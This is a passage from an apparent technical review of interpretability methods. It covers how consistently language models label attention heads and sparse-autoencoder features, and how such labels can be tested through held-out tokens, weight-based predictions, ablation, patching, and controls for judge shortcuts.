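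A low score can mean that the head has no single theme or that ChatGPT chose a poor name for it. To find out which, researchers could ask several models to name each head and have the same judges score all the names.

An earlier study, *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024), labelled heads in the same way, using ChatGPT, but checked by hand whether the descriptions fit the labels. In six CLIP models, the share of heads with at least three fitting descriptions ranged from 15% to 56%, so ChatGPT had named many heads whose descriptions mostly didn't fit the name. A more cautious model might have declined to name them, and would then have disagreed with ChatGPT on a large share of heads.

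### Heads in vision-language models

One result from vision-language models, which take both images and text, looks like nearly perfect agreement. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that contribute to eight functions, such as mathematical reasoning and drawing inferences. They gave each model short questions, each requiring one function. Qwen3-30B picked up to five of the most important tokens in each answer. The researchers averaged each head's output over those tokens and trained a simple classifier to recognise the function from the average. The accuracies for all heads map where each function seems to be.

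When GPT-5 or Llama 3.3 70B picked the tokens instead of Qwen3, the maps had a correlation of almost 1 with the original ones. For an answer about a couch, Qwen3 and GPT-5 both chose "classic", "elegant", "patterned", "detailing" and "neutral". Llama chose the same words, except that it picked "color" instead of "neutral".

Picking tokens is much easier than naming a list. The candidates are already in the answer, most of them are obviously unimportant, and the model doesn't have to choose how broad a name should be. In "The blue item is a fire hydrant", few words besides "fire" and "hydrant" are worth picking. The maps also change little when the picks differ slightly, since replacing one token of five changes only a fifth of the average. They stayed highly correlated even when the researchers used one token instead of five. The researchers had also fixed the eight functions in advance,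 so the models that picked tokens never named a head.

The models agreed less when they had to produce an answer themselves. While building the dataset, Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 check GPT-4.1's answers to the short questions, and o3 disagreed with about 39% of them. The figure doesn't apply to labels, because these questions were about images and mostly had objective answers. But it does show that models can choose nearly identical tokens and still disagree on a harder task.

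### Sparse autoencoder features

#### Two models, four scores

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. It covers about 250 features in Pythia-160M and a similar number in Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. For each feature, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini received the same passages, usually the ten that activated it most strongly, and each model described what the passages had in common. Labels for attention heads are usually based on a list of promoted tokens instead.

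Gemini Flash then scored all the descriptions in four ways:

- Detection tests whether the description helps the scorer tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not.
- Fuzzing does the same for marked tokens within a passage.
- Simulation compares the activations that the scorer predicts from the description with the real ones.
- Purity tests whether the passages that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that express the described concept.

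The table gives each score's reliability as an intraclass correlation. The last column comes from a separate test in which a model reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning.

| Score | Model | After changing the labelling model | After rewording the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pythia | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| | Apertus | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Simulation | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.86 |
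| | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Purity | Pythia | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| | Apertus | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| | Apertus | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The last column is a useful baseline because rewording should not affect a score. Detection was only slightly less reliable after a change of model than after rewording, so most features kept roughly the same detection score whichever model described them. Simulation and purity lost much more reliability, which suggests that the two models' descriptions differed in ways that affected these scores. Fuzzing was unreliable in both cases. Its average was between 0.52 and 0.56 for both labelling models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so we can learn little about the labels from its low reliability.

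Even when a score is reliable, the top-scoring features can change with the labelling model. The published overlap figures imply that the two labelling models shared only one of their ten features with the best detection scores in Pythia, and three in Apertus. Part of the difference must come from ties, since detection used only about 20 passages per feature and many features had the same score. But a researcher who kept only the ten "best-explained" features would still have kept mostly different ones after switching labelling models.

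#### Similar wording, different scores

Van der Ben and colleagues found that comparing the wording of the descriptions, which would take fewer resources, does not work as a check. When they drew five different samples of passages for one Pythia feature, Gemini Flash gave almost the same description each time (average cosine similarity 0.96), such as "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

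Van der Ben and colleagues attribute this to the passages used for scoring, and their averages support that explanation. The mean simulation score across all the Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. For Apertus, it was 0.46 and −0.13 in the same two draws. Chance differences between passages should largely cancel out over 150 or more features, so a shift this large, in the same direction for both models, more likely comes from something in the scoring that all the features shared. The instability between draws therefore probably comes more from the test than from the labels.

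Descriptions can also differ in meaning despite high similarity scores. The descriptions from Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 in Pythia and 0.84 in Apertus, which does not rule out substantial disagreement. For one Apertus feature, Gemini Flash produced "Passive voice constructions" from Wikipedia passages and "Assembly language source code" from GitHub passages, yet the average similarity of the feature's descriptions across four text collections was 0.81.

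The study also estimates how much each choice contributes to the variation in scores. The labelling model accounts for 5% to 11%, depending on the score and the model studied. The text collection and the draw of passages together account for 37% to 88%. The paper acknowledges that these shares are approximate, because the study did not test every combination of choices. Two labelling models are too few to estimate how much labelling models vary in general, and both are small and no longer recent.

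#### Consensus among three models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, used three labelling models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. DECODE is a visual tool that helps experts find SAE features with bad descriptions. Its creators tested it on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9b. To measure consensus, the tool splits the three descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar embeddings. A model that contributes p phrases gives each a weight of 1/p, so a long description does not count for more than a short one. With N models, the scores are

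group score = (number of models in the group − 1) / (N − 1) × sum of the phrases' weights

consensus = sum of the group scores / N

Suppose one model outputs "cities", another "cities; travel" and a third "places". If the two "cities" phrases form one group and the rest stay separate, the group scores 1/2 × (1 + 1/2) = 0.75, and the consensus is 0.25. If the tool also puts "places" in that group, the group scores 1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1) = 2.5, and the consensus rises to 0.83. The consensus therefore depends heavily on how similar two phrases must be for the tool to group them. When each model outputs exactly one phrase, the consensus is the proportion of model pairs that match, with no correction for chance.

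Low consensus between the models may partly reflect differences in the evidence they received. Llama received 20 passages per feature, chosen to cover both weak and strong activations. The GPT and Gemini descriptions were taken from Neuronpedia, where the models had received different inputs. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the evidence.

High consensus was not always reliable either. For feature 582, one expert could not find a concept in the passages and adopted the consensus phrase "careful examination of records". On rereading, the expert found several passages that did not match and marked the description as needing revision. For feature 10361, however, the consensus was right. Another expert read the phrase "missing" first, found few matching passages, and rejected it. The expert later noticed that the passages expressed the idea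 in other words, such as "citation omitted", and accepted the description.

These are single cases, but they show how a shared label can influence the person checking it. Kim, Lee and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the evidence before the models' descriptions.

### Naming tasks outside interpretability

The closest task outside interpretability is naming groups of research papers from lists of terms. Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, took 15,000 papers from each of four fields, grouped them by topic and extracted 12 characteristic terms per group. A model might name a group "Particle physics" if its terms include "higgs", "lepton" and "neutrino mass". As with top-k lists, the terms are ranked and the name need not be one of them.

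The whole procedure was run ten times for each setting to compare the effect of a change with the ordinary variation between runs. The average cosine similarity between the labels from two settings was measured, and the difference was converted into a z-score. Scores below about −1.6 indicate a change clearly larger than the ordinary variation.

| Change from the baseline | Average similarity | z-score |
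|---|---|---|
| No instruction to act as a librarian | 0.97 | −0.27 to −0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | −0.56 to −0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4o | 0.95 | −1.09 to −1.29 |
| Terms only, without paper titles or journals | 0.95 to 0.96 | −0.73 to −1.03 |
| Paper titles only | 0.92 | −1.60 to −2.17 |

The labels changed most when the model received only the titles of prominent papers instead of the term lists. Changing the model had a moderate effect, which was larger when the models differed more in capability. Removing one instruction had almost no effect. Lists of 12 terms gave much the same labels as lists of 16, but shorter lists gave less specific ones.

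Murray and colleagues compared only OpenAI models, because other companies' models often returned answers in the wrong format. Models from the same company are likely to share training data and phrasing, so labels may vary more between models from different companies than the study found.

Two other studies compared models from different companies. One of them, *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (2026), had Claude and ChatGPT freely name 28 concepts, each a group of things with shared attributes. The models agreed on names for 16 of the concepts (57%), and the human judges fully agreed with 11 of those names. On the other 12 concepts, the judges' preferences depended partly on personal taste, such as whether they accepted a short name that only made sense in context.

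Agreement was higher with fixed categories. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 to sort 32,768 texts by subject. Each pair of models agreed on between 72% and 75% of the texts, and the paper's overall conclusions were the same with each labelling model. Similarly, a claim such as "most heads with clear themes are in the later layers" might still hold with a different labelling model, even if the label of any particular head is uncertain.

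Disagreement between models also depends on the item. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 models classify texts that people had already labelled. The models agreed with a human annotator about 89% of the time on texts that people found clear, compared with 66% on texts that divided people. On the divisive texts, the models also disagreed more with each other, and most were more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. If the same holds for lists from heads, changing the model will hardly affect the label of an obvious list like " cities", but may often change the label of a mixed one.

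### Sources of variation

Running two labelling models on some lists and comparing their labels is not enough to explain why the labels differ. At least six factors could contribute, and researchers can vary each one separately.

The effect of changing the labelling model is how much two models' labels differ when both receive exactly the same request, beyond the variation one model would produce by chance if given that request repeatedly.

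A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same request can produce "cities" once and "urban places" the next time. Murray and colleagues' ten runs capture this chance variation, but Van der Ben and colleagues' five draws do not isolate it, because each draw also changed the passages the model read.

Prompt wording covers changes to the labelling prompt that should not affect the label, such as asking "What do these tokens share?" instead of "Find the common theme". Rewording a finished label, as van der Ben and colleagues did, tests the scorer instead. Jiang and colleagues' maps changed noticeably when they removed context from the questions, but this altered the input to the model they were studying, not the labelling prompt, so the heads themselves may have behaved differently.

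Models also differ in how detailed their labels are. GPT-4o mini tended to write longer descriptions than Gemini Flash, so van der Ben and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ten-word limit. The limit lowered simulation scores for both models on Apertus but had little effect on Pythia. Without a limit, two models may seem to disagree about a head when one label is only more specific, as with "places" and "capital cities in Asia".

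Labelling models also differ in how readily they abstain. Van der Ben and colleagues instructed both models to report when a pattern was unclear, but two models can apply "unclear" very differently. The three experts who tested DECODE reached kappas of 0.48 to 0.66 with one another, and they too differed mainly in how readily they decided that a feature had no coherent pattern. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for kinds of text on which two language models perform differently, the labelling model first decides whether a group of words and their contexts is coherent, and names the group only if it is. In a second round, the model can keep the name, replace it or reject the group. Recording the decision about coherence separately would show whether two labelling models disagree about the theme or only about whether there is one.

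The last source of differences between labels is the input to the labelling model. For a head, this input includes the number of tokens, their scores, the lowest-ranked tokens and the text prompt. For a feature that responds to infections, Gemini Flash described bacterial species when it read general web text and computer viruses when it read code. Both descriptions were accurate for the passages it read. Two labelling models that receive different evidence could likewise disagree and both be right.

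### A crossed design

To separate these sources, researchers could test every combination of them on the same lists. Any two answers could then differ in one respect only. A design of manageable size might look like this:

| Source | Settings |
|---|---|
| Labelling model | Four models from different companies |
| Repeated sampling | Three identical requests |
| Prompt wording | Three versions with the same meaning |
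| Level of detail | A category of one or two words, or a specific phrase of up to ten |
| Abstention | The prompt offers "no pattern", or does not mention it |
| Input | Five tokens, twenty tokens, or twenty tokens with the text prompt |

This makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 432 requests per list, or 43,200 for 100 lists. Van der Ben and colleagues made about 46,000 requests in total, so 43,200 is realistic.

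Sixty of the lists could come from real heads at different depths, and should include ambiguous ones such as " fewer", " number" and " plural". Another 20 could contain a theme that the researchers planted, to test whether a labelling model finds it. The last 20 could be the top tokens of random vectors, to measure how often the model invents a theme. The planted and random lists have no text prompts, so the researchers would borrow prompts from real heads. If a model then labels a random list "capital cities" because the borrowed prompt mentions a capital, it has taken the label from the prompt rather than the tokens.

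A judge model could again measure the similarity of two labels by the overlap between the test words they fit. For each source of variation, the researchers would average this similarity over all pairs of answers to the same list that differ only in that source, then subtract that average from the average for identical requests. Suppose the average similarity is 0.90 for identical requests, 0.75 for requests that differ only in the model, and 0.60 for those that differ only in the input. Changing the model then lowers the similarity by 0.15, and changing the input lowers it by 0.30.

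Abstentions, where a model names no theme for a list, need a separate analysis. Suppose model A names a theme in 60 of 100 lists and model B in 40. If B's 40 are all among A's 60, the models disagree on only 20 lists about whether there is a theme, and B may have a stricter threshold. If they share 24 lists, as we would expect by chance, they disagree on 52 and appear to find patterns in different lists. A clearer definition of "pattern" might fix a difference in threshold, but probably not a difference in which lists the models find patterns in.

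The design can also show whether one source changes the effect of another. Labels for the "ant" list might differ between models when the input contains only the tokens, but agree when it also includes the prompt. Adding the prompt would then improve the labels more than adding a fifth model.

The judge should stay the same, because changing it would add another source of variation. The researchers could repeat part of the analysis with a judge from another company to see whether the results depend on the judge. They should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole lists, not single answers. Four models are enough to show how much those four differ, but not to predict how a new one will behave.

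A smaller version would start from one baseline and change one setting at a time. It would take 3,000 requests for 100 lists, with three requests per list for each of ten combinations of settings. This would measure each source of variation separately, but it could not show, for example, whether the text prompt makes the models' labels more similar. Testing that would also require running the three other models with the two other inputs, which adds 1,800 requests.

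## Testing a label against the head

Several labelling models can agree on a label for a list of tokens and still be wrong about the head, because the list is their only input. Testing a label means using it to predict something outside that input, such as other tokens in the ranking, the head's output on new prompts, or how changing that output affects the answers of the model that contains the head. Each prediction tests a different claim implied by a label like "city head", so a label can pass one test and fail another.

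*Position*, the paper by Joshi and colleagues on causal claims in interpretability, sorts evidence in a similar way. If a description predicts where a component is active, that establishes an association. An ablation, which removes a component's output by setting it to zero or to its average, shows the effect of that removal on the prompts tested. Neither result is enough to conclude that the component represents the concept in the description.

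### Hidden tokens and decoys

The test that needs the least compute splits the list in two. The labelling model gets one half and names its theme. A judge model then gets the label and a shuffled mix of the hidden half and an equal number of decoys (tokens from elsewhere), and picks out the tokens that fit the label.

The idea comes from topic modelling, a statistical method that finds "topics" in a collection of texts. A topic is a ranking of words, much like a head's projection, and researchers used to judge topics by reading the top few words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) replaced this with a task called word intrusion. Mayhew's (2013) slides on the paper list the steps, which are to choose a topic at random, take its five most probable words, add a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, shuffle the six, and ask someone to find the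 intruder. This is easy if the five words belong together. Chang and colleagues found that topic models that predicted unseen text better could have topics that made less sense to people, so measuring numerical fit can't replace this kind of test.

The intruder has to be probable in another topic because a word that is rare everywhere would stand out for its rarity. Likewise, decoys for a head's list should come from other heads' lists and match the hidden tokens in frequency, script and capitalization.

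Suppose a list has 20 distinct words, and the labelling model sees ten of them. The judge gets the other ten mixed with ten decoys, and uses the label to pick the ten that came from the list. Guessing gives five correct picks on average, and eight or more about 1.2% of the time. For one head, eight correct picks would be good evidence that the label fits. But if a researcher tests all 1,024 heads of a small Llama 3 model, about 12 would reach eight by chance.

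The decoys also determine how precise a label has to be. If the decoys are all verbs, the labels "cities" and "places" will both pass. Adding rivers and countries to them separates the two labels. For the list made up of versions of "ant", the hidden tokens might include "anti" and the decoys "beetle". A judge given the label "insects" would pick "beetle", so the test would correctly reject the label.

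#### Random heads and shuffled lists

A pass rate means little unless we know how often the same pipeline passes labels for lists that have no theme. We can estimate this using top-k lists from random vectors, or from random matrices that imitate real OV matrices, which suit methods that start from a head's weights. Elhelo and Geva used such matrices to check their test for known relations but not their labelling pipeline, where the check would have been at least as useful.

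Shuffled lists are a stricter control. The researcher swaps tokens between heads, keeping each token at its original rank. Commas and other tokens that appear in many lists remain as common as before, so any labels that still pass depend on those tokens or on chance. If the lists contain pairs of source and target tokens, the researcher can also shuffle the targets within a single head. For the head that maps days to months and months to years, the label "periods of time" should still pass after this shuffle, but "maps a period to a longer one" should fail.

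Suppose labels pass for 60% of real heads and 15% of shuffled lists. If every head with a real theme passes, the share t of such heads satisfies

0.60 = t + 0.15(1 − t)

which gives t = 53%. About 12% of the labels that passed would then belong to heads without a theme. A researcher who reported only the 60% would be overstating the result, though not by much.

### Predictions on new prompts

To test what a label implies about the head's behaviour, the researcher writes down which new prompts should make the head promote the theme and which should not. The researcher can then compare the scores of theme words on each prompt with those of unrelated words of similar frequency. If the test used only prompts that should make the head promote the theme, a head that promotes city names on every prompt would pass as one that responds to questions about capitals.

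Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a feature that seemed to respond when the current token had earlier come just before "board", so that "board" might follow again. They wrote a simple rule to detect such places in text and compared it with the feature in both directions. Except at its weakest activations, the feature was active almost only in places that fitted the rule. In a million tokens, they found 68 places that fitted the rule but did not activate the feature. They read all 68 and concluded that "board" would have been a bad prediction there, often because a stronger repetition made another word more likely.

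The most informative new prompts differ from old ones only in the feature that the label names. Kissane and colleagues suspected that, of two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, head 1 continues a repeated pattern only after at least two tokens match, while head 5 needs only one. On random repeated tokens, head 1's average attention to the predicted position rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 as the match got longer, while head 5's was already 0.7 with short matches. They then took real text with long repetitions and changed one token to shorten the match to a single token. Head 1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, and head 5's stayed at 0.43. A vague label such as "induction" would fit both heads without predicting these results.

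Testing every case a label covers can also reveal exceptions. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Their examples all suggested that it did so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

A label can also do well on generated prompts and badly on ordinary text. For the head that responds to places that don't belong together, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. But many of the ordinary texts on which the head was most active did not clearly fit the description, and some were not about places at all. The generated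 sentences therefore support the narrow claim about cities and countries very well, but do not show that detecting such mismatches is what the head mostly does.

#### Predictions from the weights

Elhelo and Geva tested predictions for every head at once by comparing relation scores computed from the weights with scores measured on four kinds of prompt. The table shows the correlation between the two scores across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B for some of the relations. The second column gives the results when each head could attend only to the source word.

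| Relation | Correlation, source word only | Correlation, full prompt | Highest weight-based score of any head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying names | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Word to homophone | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Job to workplace | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

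Elhelo and Geva tested 19 relations in this model, and 16 had correlations between 0.71 and 0.95 when the heads attended only to the source word. They note that some of the low correlations are for relations that no head implements well, such as job to workplace. This can't be the whole explanation, since homophones have an even lower top score but a correlation of 0.85.

The predictions also held up for words that the tokenizer splits. The weight-based scores use only single-token words, but for 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation on multi-token words was at most 0.05 lower, and sometimes higher. For the other 11, it was up to 0.13 lower.

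These correlations are stronger evidence about the method than about any one head. Only five of the model's 1,024 heads pass the threshold for country to capital, so most heads have scores near zero, and a high correlation mainly means that the weights identify roughly the right few. An individual score can still be far off, as it was for the name-copying head in GPT-2 small on one kind of prompt. Each label based on weights therefore needs to be checked on real prompts.

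### Removing the heads

To test whether the model actually uses what a head promotes, Elhelo and Geva ranked heads by their score for a relation and set the outputs of the top ones to zero at the last position of the prompt. They removed up to 150 heads, or 250 in Llama-3.1 70B, including many below their 15% threshold. They also removed equally large random sets of other heads, and checked how removing the relation heads affected tasks that need a different relation.

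| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Without relation heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, word to first letter | 150 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96, 0.67 |
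| GPT-2 XL, object to category | 99 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93, 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92, 0.92 |

In the first row, Pythia 12B could not name any capitals without the 75 heads, but it did as well as before on the other tasks. Removing random heads instead made almost no difference. The label "country to capital" therefore identifies a set of heads that the model needs specifically for naming capitals.

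In GPT-2 XL, removing the heads labelled for object categories also reduced performance on the category task, but it did nearly as much damage to the only other task tested. These heads therefore matter, but not specifically for categories. Without the second task, the result would have seemed to support the label.

The last row is the hardest to interpret. Removing 133 heads that map countries to languages barely affected the ability of Llama-3.1 70B to name a country's language. The labels may still correctly describe what the heads write, because the weight-based and measured scores for this relation correlated at 0.88 in the same model on other prompts. The larger model may also have the information in feed-forward layers or in heads that the method missed. Or it may have brought the language to the last position through earlier positions, where the researchers did not remove the heads.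 So "promotes the language of a country" can be a good label for these heads even though the model mostly doesn't need them to name languages.

All these results are for groups of heads. If removing 75 heads together brings accuracy to zero, we still know very little about what any one of them contributes. Elhelo and Geva also drew their random heads from the whole model, although relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, so part of any difference between removing relation heads and removing random heads could come from which layers the heads are in.

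#### The problem of circularity

Another objection to ablating labelled heads is that a head with " cities" at the top of its projection adds directly to the logits of city words, so removing it lowers those logits unless later layers compensate. If a researcher measures only that drop, the ablation provides no evidence for the label beyond the projection itself.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* deals with this objection directly. Its method, LOCOS, looks for heads that find an answer in a long text when the answer requires some inference. For example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" but write a vector that points towards "Yuki", the name of the person the question is about. The contribution from position j to the logit of the answer token y is

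φⱼ = Aⱼ · (O V xⱼ) · u

where Aⱼ is the attention weight, O V xⱼ is what the head writes when it attends to that position, and u is the answer's unembedding vector. LOCOS adds up φ over the sentence that contains the answer and subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. A head that raises the answer's logit wherever it attends therefore gets a low score.

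The researchers disabled the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing their queries with an average query. The model's score on such questions, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 heads from the strongest method based on attention patterns lowered the score only to 0.292, and disabling random heads never lowered it below 0.358.

To test for circularity, they also disabled the heads at the bottom of the LOCOS ranking. These heads contribute as strongly to the answer's logit as the top heads, but mostly from irrelevant parts of the text. The model's score stayed close to its level with random heads disabled, so the collapse without the top heads was not simply the result of removing vectors that point towards the answer. Recall of memorised facts and simple arithmetic also stayed normal without the top heads, which rules out general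 damage to the model.

In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked heads by activation patching, which tests a component's causal effect by replacing its output in one run with its output from another. The top ten heads in this ranking and the top ten by LOCOS shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The paper therefore claims only that the heads are important together, not that each one is important.

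#### Reversing and amplifying heads

Basile and colleagues used matching pursuit to find heads, then tested them by reversing the sign of each head's output, so that y became −y. This changes the residual stream by −2y, twice as much as setting the head to zero, and may make the model do something that no ordinary input would cause. A large effect is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that the head normally matters. But they used a better random control than most, with ten sets of heads from the same layers.

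In Mistral-7B, reversing as few as eight heads selected for country names noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on quiz questions whose answer is a country. Accuracy on other questions fell less, and reversing random heads had no significant effect. Reversing heads selected with the plain logit lens, by the average logit each gave to country names, reduced accuracy equally on both kinds of question. The logit lens had found heads that matter for answering questions, but the label "country names" did not describe their role.

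Matching pursuit had a smaller advantage for toxic language. On one set of provocative prompts, reversing 32 heads chosen with matching pursuit cut toxic replies to 49% of the original number, compared with 68% for heads chosen with the logit lens and 95% for random heads. With eight heads, matching pursuit and the logit lens performed about equally well (83% and 81%).

Strengthening a head's output can also test its label. In LLaVA-NeXT, a model that writes captions for images, reversing the outputs of 16 colour heads removed almost all colour words. A dachshund's "pink sweater", for example, became a "sweater". Multiplying the same outputs by five made the model mention the dog's colours as well. Neither change reduced caption quality much. Correctly predicting the effects of both strengthening and reversing a head's output is a harder test of a label than predicting only damage.

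#### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Removal and reversal both show what goes wrong without a head's normal output. Patching can show whether the output carries the information that the label describes. Yang and colleagues patched their lexical task heads, whose lists contain words for the task. They averaged the outputs of these heads over prompts such as "The capital city of Japan is", then inserted the scaled averages while the model processed prompts such as "Japan:", which do not state the task. The model had answered these shorter prompts wrongly, but gave the capital more often with the inserted outputs. Across 17 tasks, the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of normal performance.

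In the control, the same heads' outputs came from prompts about a related task, such as "The currency used in Japan is". Inserting these outputs helped the model name capitals much less. The heads, layers and receiving prompts were the same, so the difference must come from what the heads wrote. An ablation cannot isolate this effect, because it only removes the heads' output.

The experiment still doesn't prove that the listed words are the part that matters, because a head's average output on capital prompts may also contain information that has no readable projection. The experiment also tests a group of heads chosen by a loose matching rule.

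#### When consistent labels and importance diverge

If a clear label signals an important head, removing heads with clear labels should harm performance more than removing others. Madasu and colleagues tested this in six CLIP models by disabling either the heads whose label fitted all five of their image descriptions or the heads whose label fitted at most one. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

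| CLIP model | All heads | Without consistent heads | Without inconsistent heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16-OpenAI | 78.10 | 63.93 | 76.44 |
| ViT-B-32-OpenAI | 75.68 | 71.31 | 73.61 |
| ViT-L-14-LAION | 88.29 | 86.48 | 88.19 |
| ViT-B-32-datacomp | 72.07 | 70.50 | 70.43 |
| ViT-L-14-OpenAI | 86.94 | 86.29 | 85.97 |
| ViT-B-16-LAION | 82.82 | 78.91 | 75.38 |

In the last model, removing the inconsistent heads lowered the score by 7.4 points, while removing the consistent ones lowered it by only 3.9. Removing the inconsistent heads also did slightly more damage in two other models. On two other image sets, CIFAR-100 and Food-101, removing the consistent heads did more damage in all six models, so the general trend holds. Madasu and colleagues also found that removing consistent heads did more damage than removing the same number of random ones. However, the table does not equalise the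 number of heads in the two groups, which could explain part of the difference in either direction.

The heads whose descriptions didn't fit any one label contributed 7.4 points to a model's accuracy on that task. This exception matters more for labelling than the trend does, because someone who kept only clearly labelled heads for further study would have left out the heads that contributed most.

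### What ablation cannot show

#### Backup heads

A small ablation effect does not prove that a head is unimportant, because other heads may take over. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup name movers, which start to contribute when the ordinary name movers are removed. Suppose a name mover adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary", and removing it makes backup heads add 1.7 more than usual. The ablation then lowers the logit by only 0.3.

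If removing one head has no effect, a researcher can remove all the heads with the same label at once, which may include its backups. When Elhelo and Geva applied their weight-based score to every head in GPT-2 small, they found 21 heads that copy names besides the three known name movers, and six of these were known backups. The score missed one known backup name mover, so this approach is not completely reliable.

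#### Several roles

Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles. They acknowledge that the estimate relies on their own reading of the features and that some heads may have a single role they didn't recognise.

They confirmed one case without using the features. Head 2 in layer 10 seemed to copy digits, as in "Image 5/8" after an earlier "Image 2/8", and also to predict the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. On test sets for both tasks, removing this head hurt performance more than removing any other head in its layer. An experimenter with only one of these test sets would have confirmed a label, such as "copies digits", that missed the head's other role.

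One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends between the parts of a year, joins the pieces of long words, and helps measure the width of a line of text. Ablating a head on one task can't reveal its roles in other tasks, so a label that passes an ablation test should name the task used.

#### Importance for another reason

Ablating a head removes its whole output vector, including the parts unrelated to the label. A head labelled "cities" might matter because it changes how strongly the model favours common words, or because its output affects where a later head attends. In either case, the model would do worse without the head, and the label would wrongly seem to explain why.

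A researcher can test the labelled part alone by removing only the component of y in the span of the theme words' unembedding vectors. In the small example with y = (2, 0.5, 1) and "city" as the only theme word, this leaves (0, 0.5, 1). The score of "city" falls from 2 to 0, and the comma keeps its score of 3. As a control, the researcher removes an equally long component along unrelated words. If removing the theme component causes most of the damage of a full ablation, and the control does not, there is good reason to think that the labelled meaning matters.

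A negative result is harder to interpret, because the test would miss a correct label if later layers read the theme along a direction other than the unembedding vectors.

### Scores that do not depend on the label

Testing a thousand heads requires automatic scoring, usually with a judge model that uses the label to make predictions. If the judge can make those predictions without the label, a high score is not evidence that the label is right. Two papers from autumn 2026 show that judges can do this in common tests.

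*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing results for 500 SAE features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. In fuzzing, a language model judges whether marked tokens in a passage fit the feature's description. The passages that activate a feature are usually 17 tokens long and cut so that the strongest activation is in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the text, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the actual scoring.

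The stored results do not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in the non-matching passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score only 0.880. But a rule that just counts the marks, regardless of their positions, scored 0.969.

The language models rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, which suggests they weren't simply relying on that rule. But their score alone could not show whether they used the description. Chen cut passages at random places and had a decision model called Jev predict the activations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it saw the right descriptions and 0.013 when it saw descriptions of other features. Although 0.331 is lower than 0.838, this comparison is much better evidence that the descriptions were used.

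In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which a language model reads an explanation of a text classifier and predicts its answers. They chose texts so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half. Someone who always gave the correct class would match the classifier 50% of the time. Without explanations or examples, the language model matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Explanations improved this only slightly, apparently because the language model mostly solved the classification task itself.

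Replacing the class names with "Class 1" and "Class 2" prevents this shortcut but allows another. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only revealed which class each placeholder stood for. It beat all the genuine explanations of the same type, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

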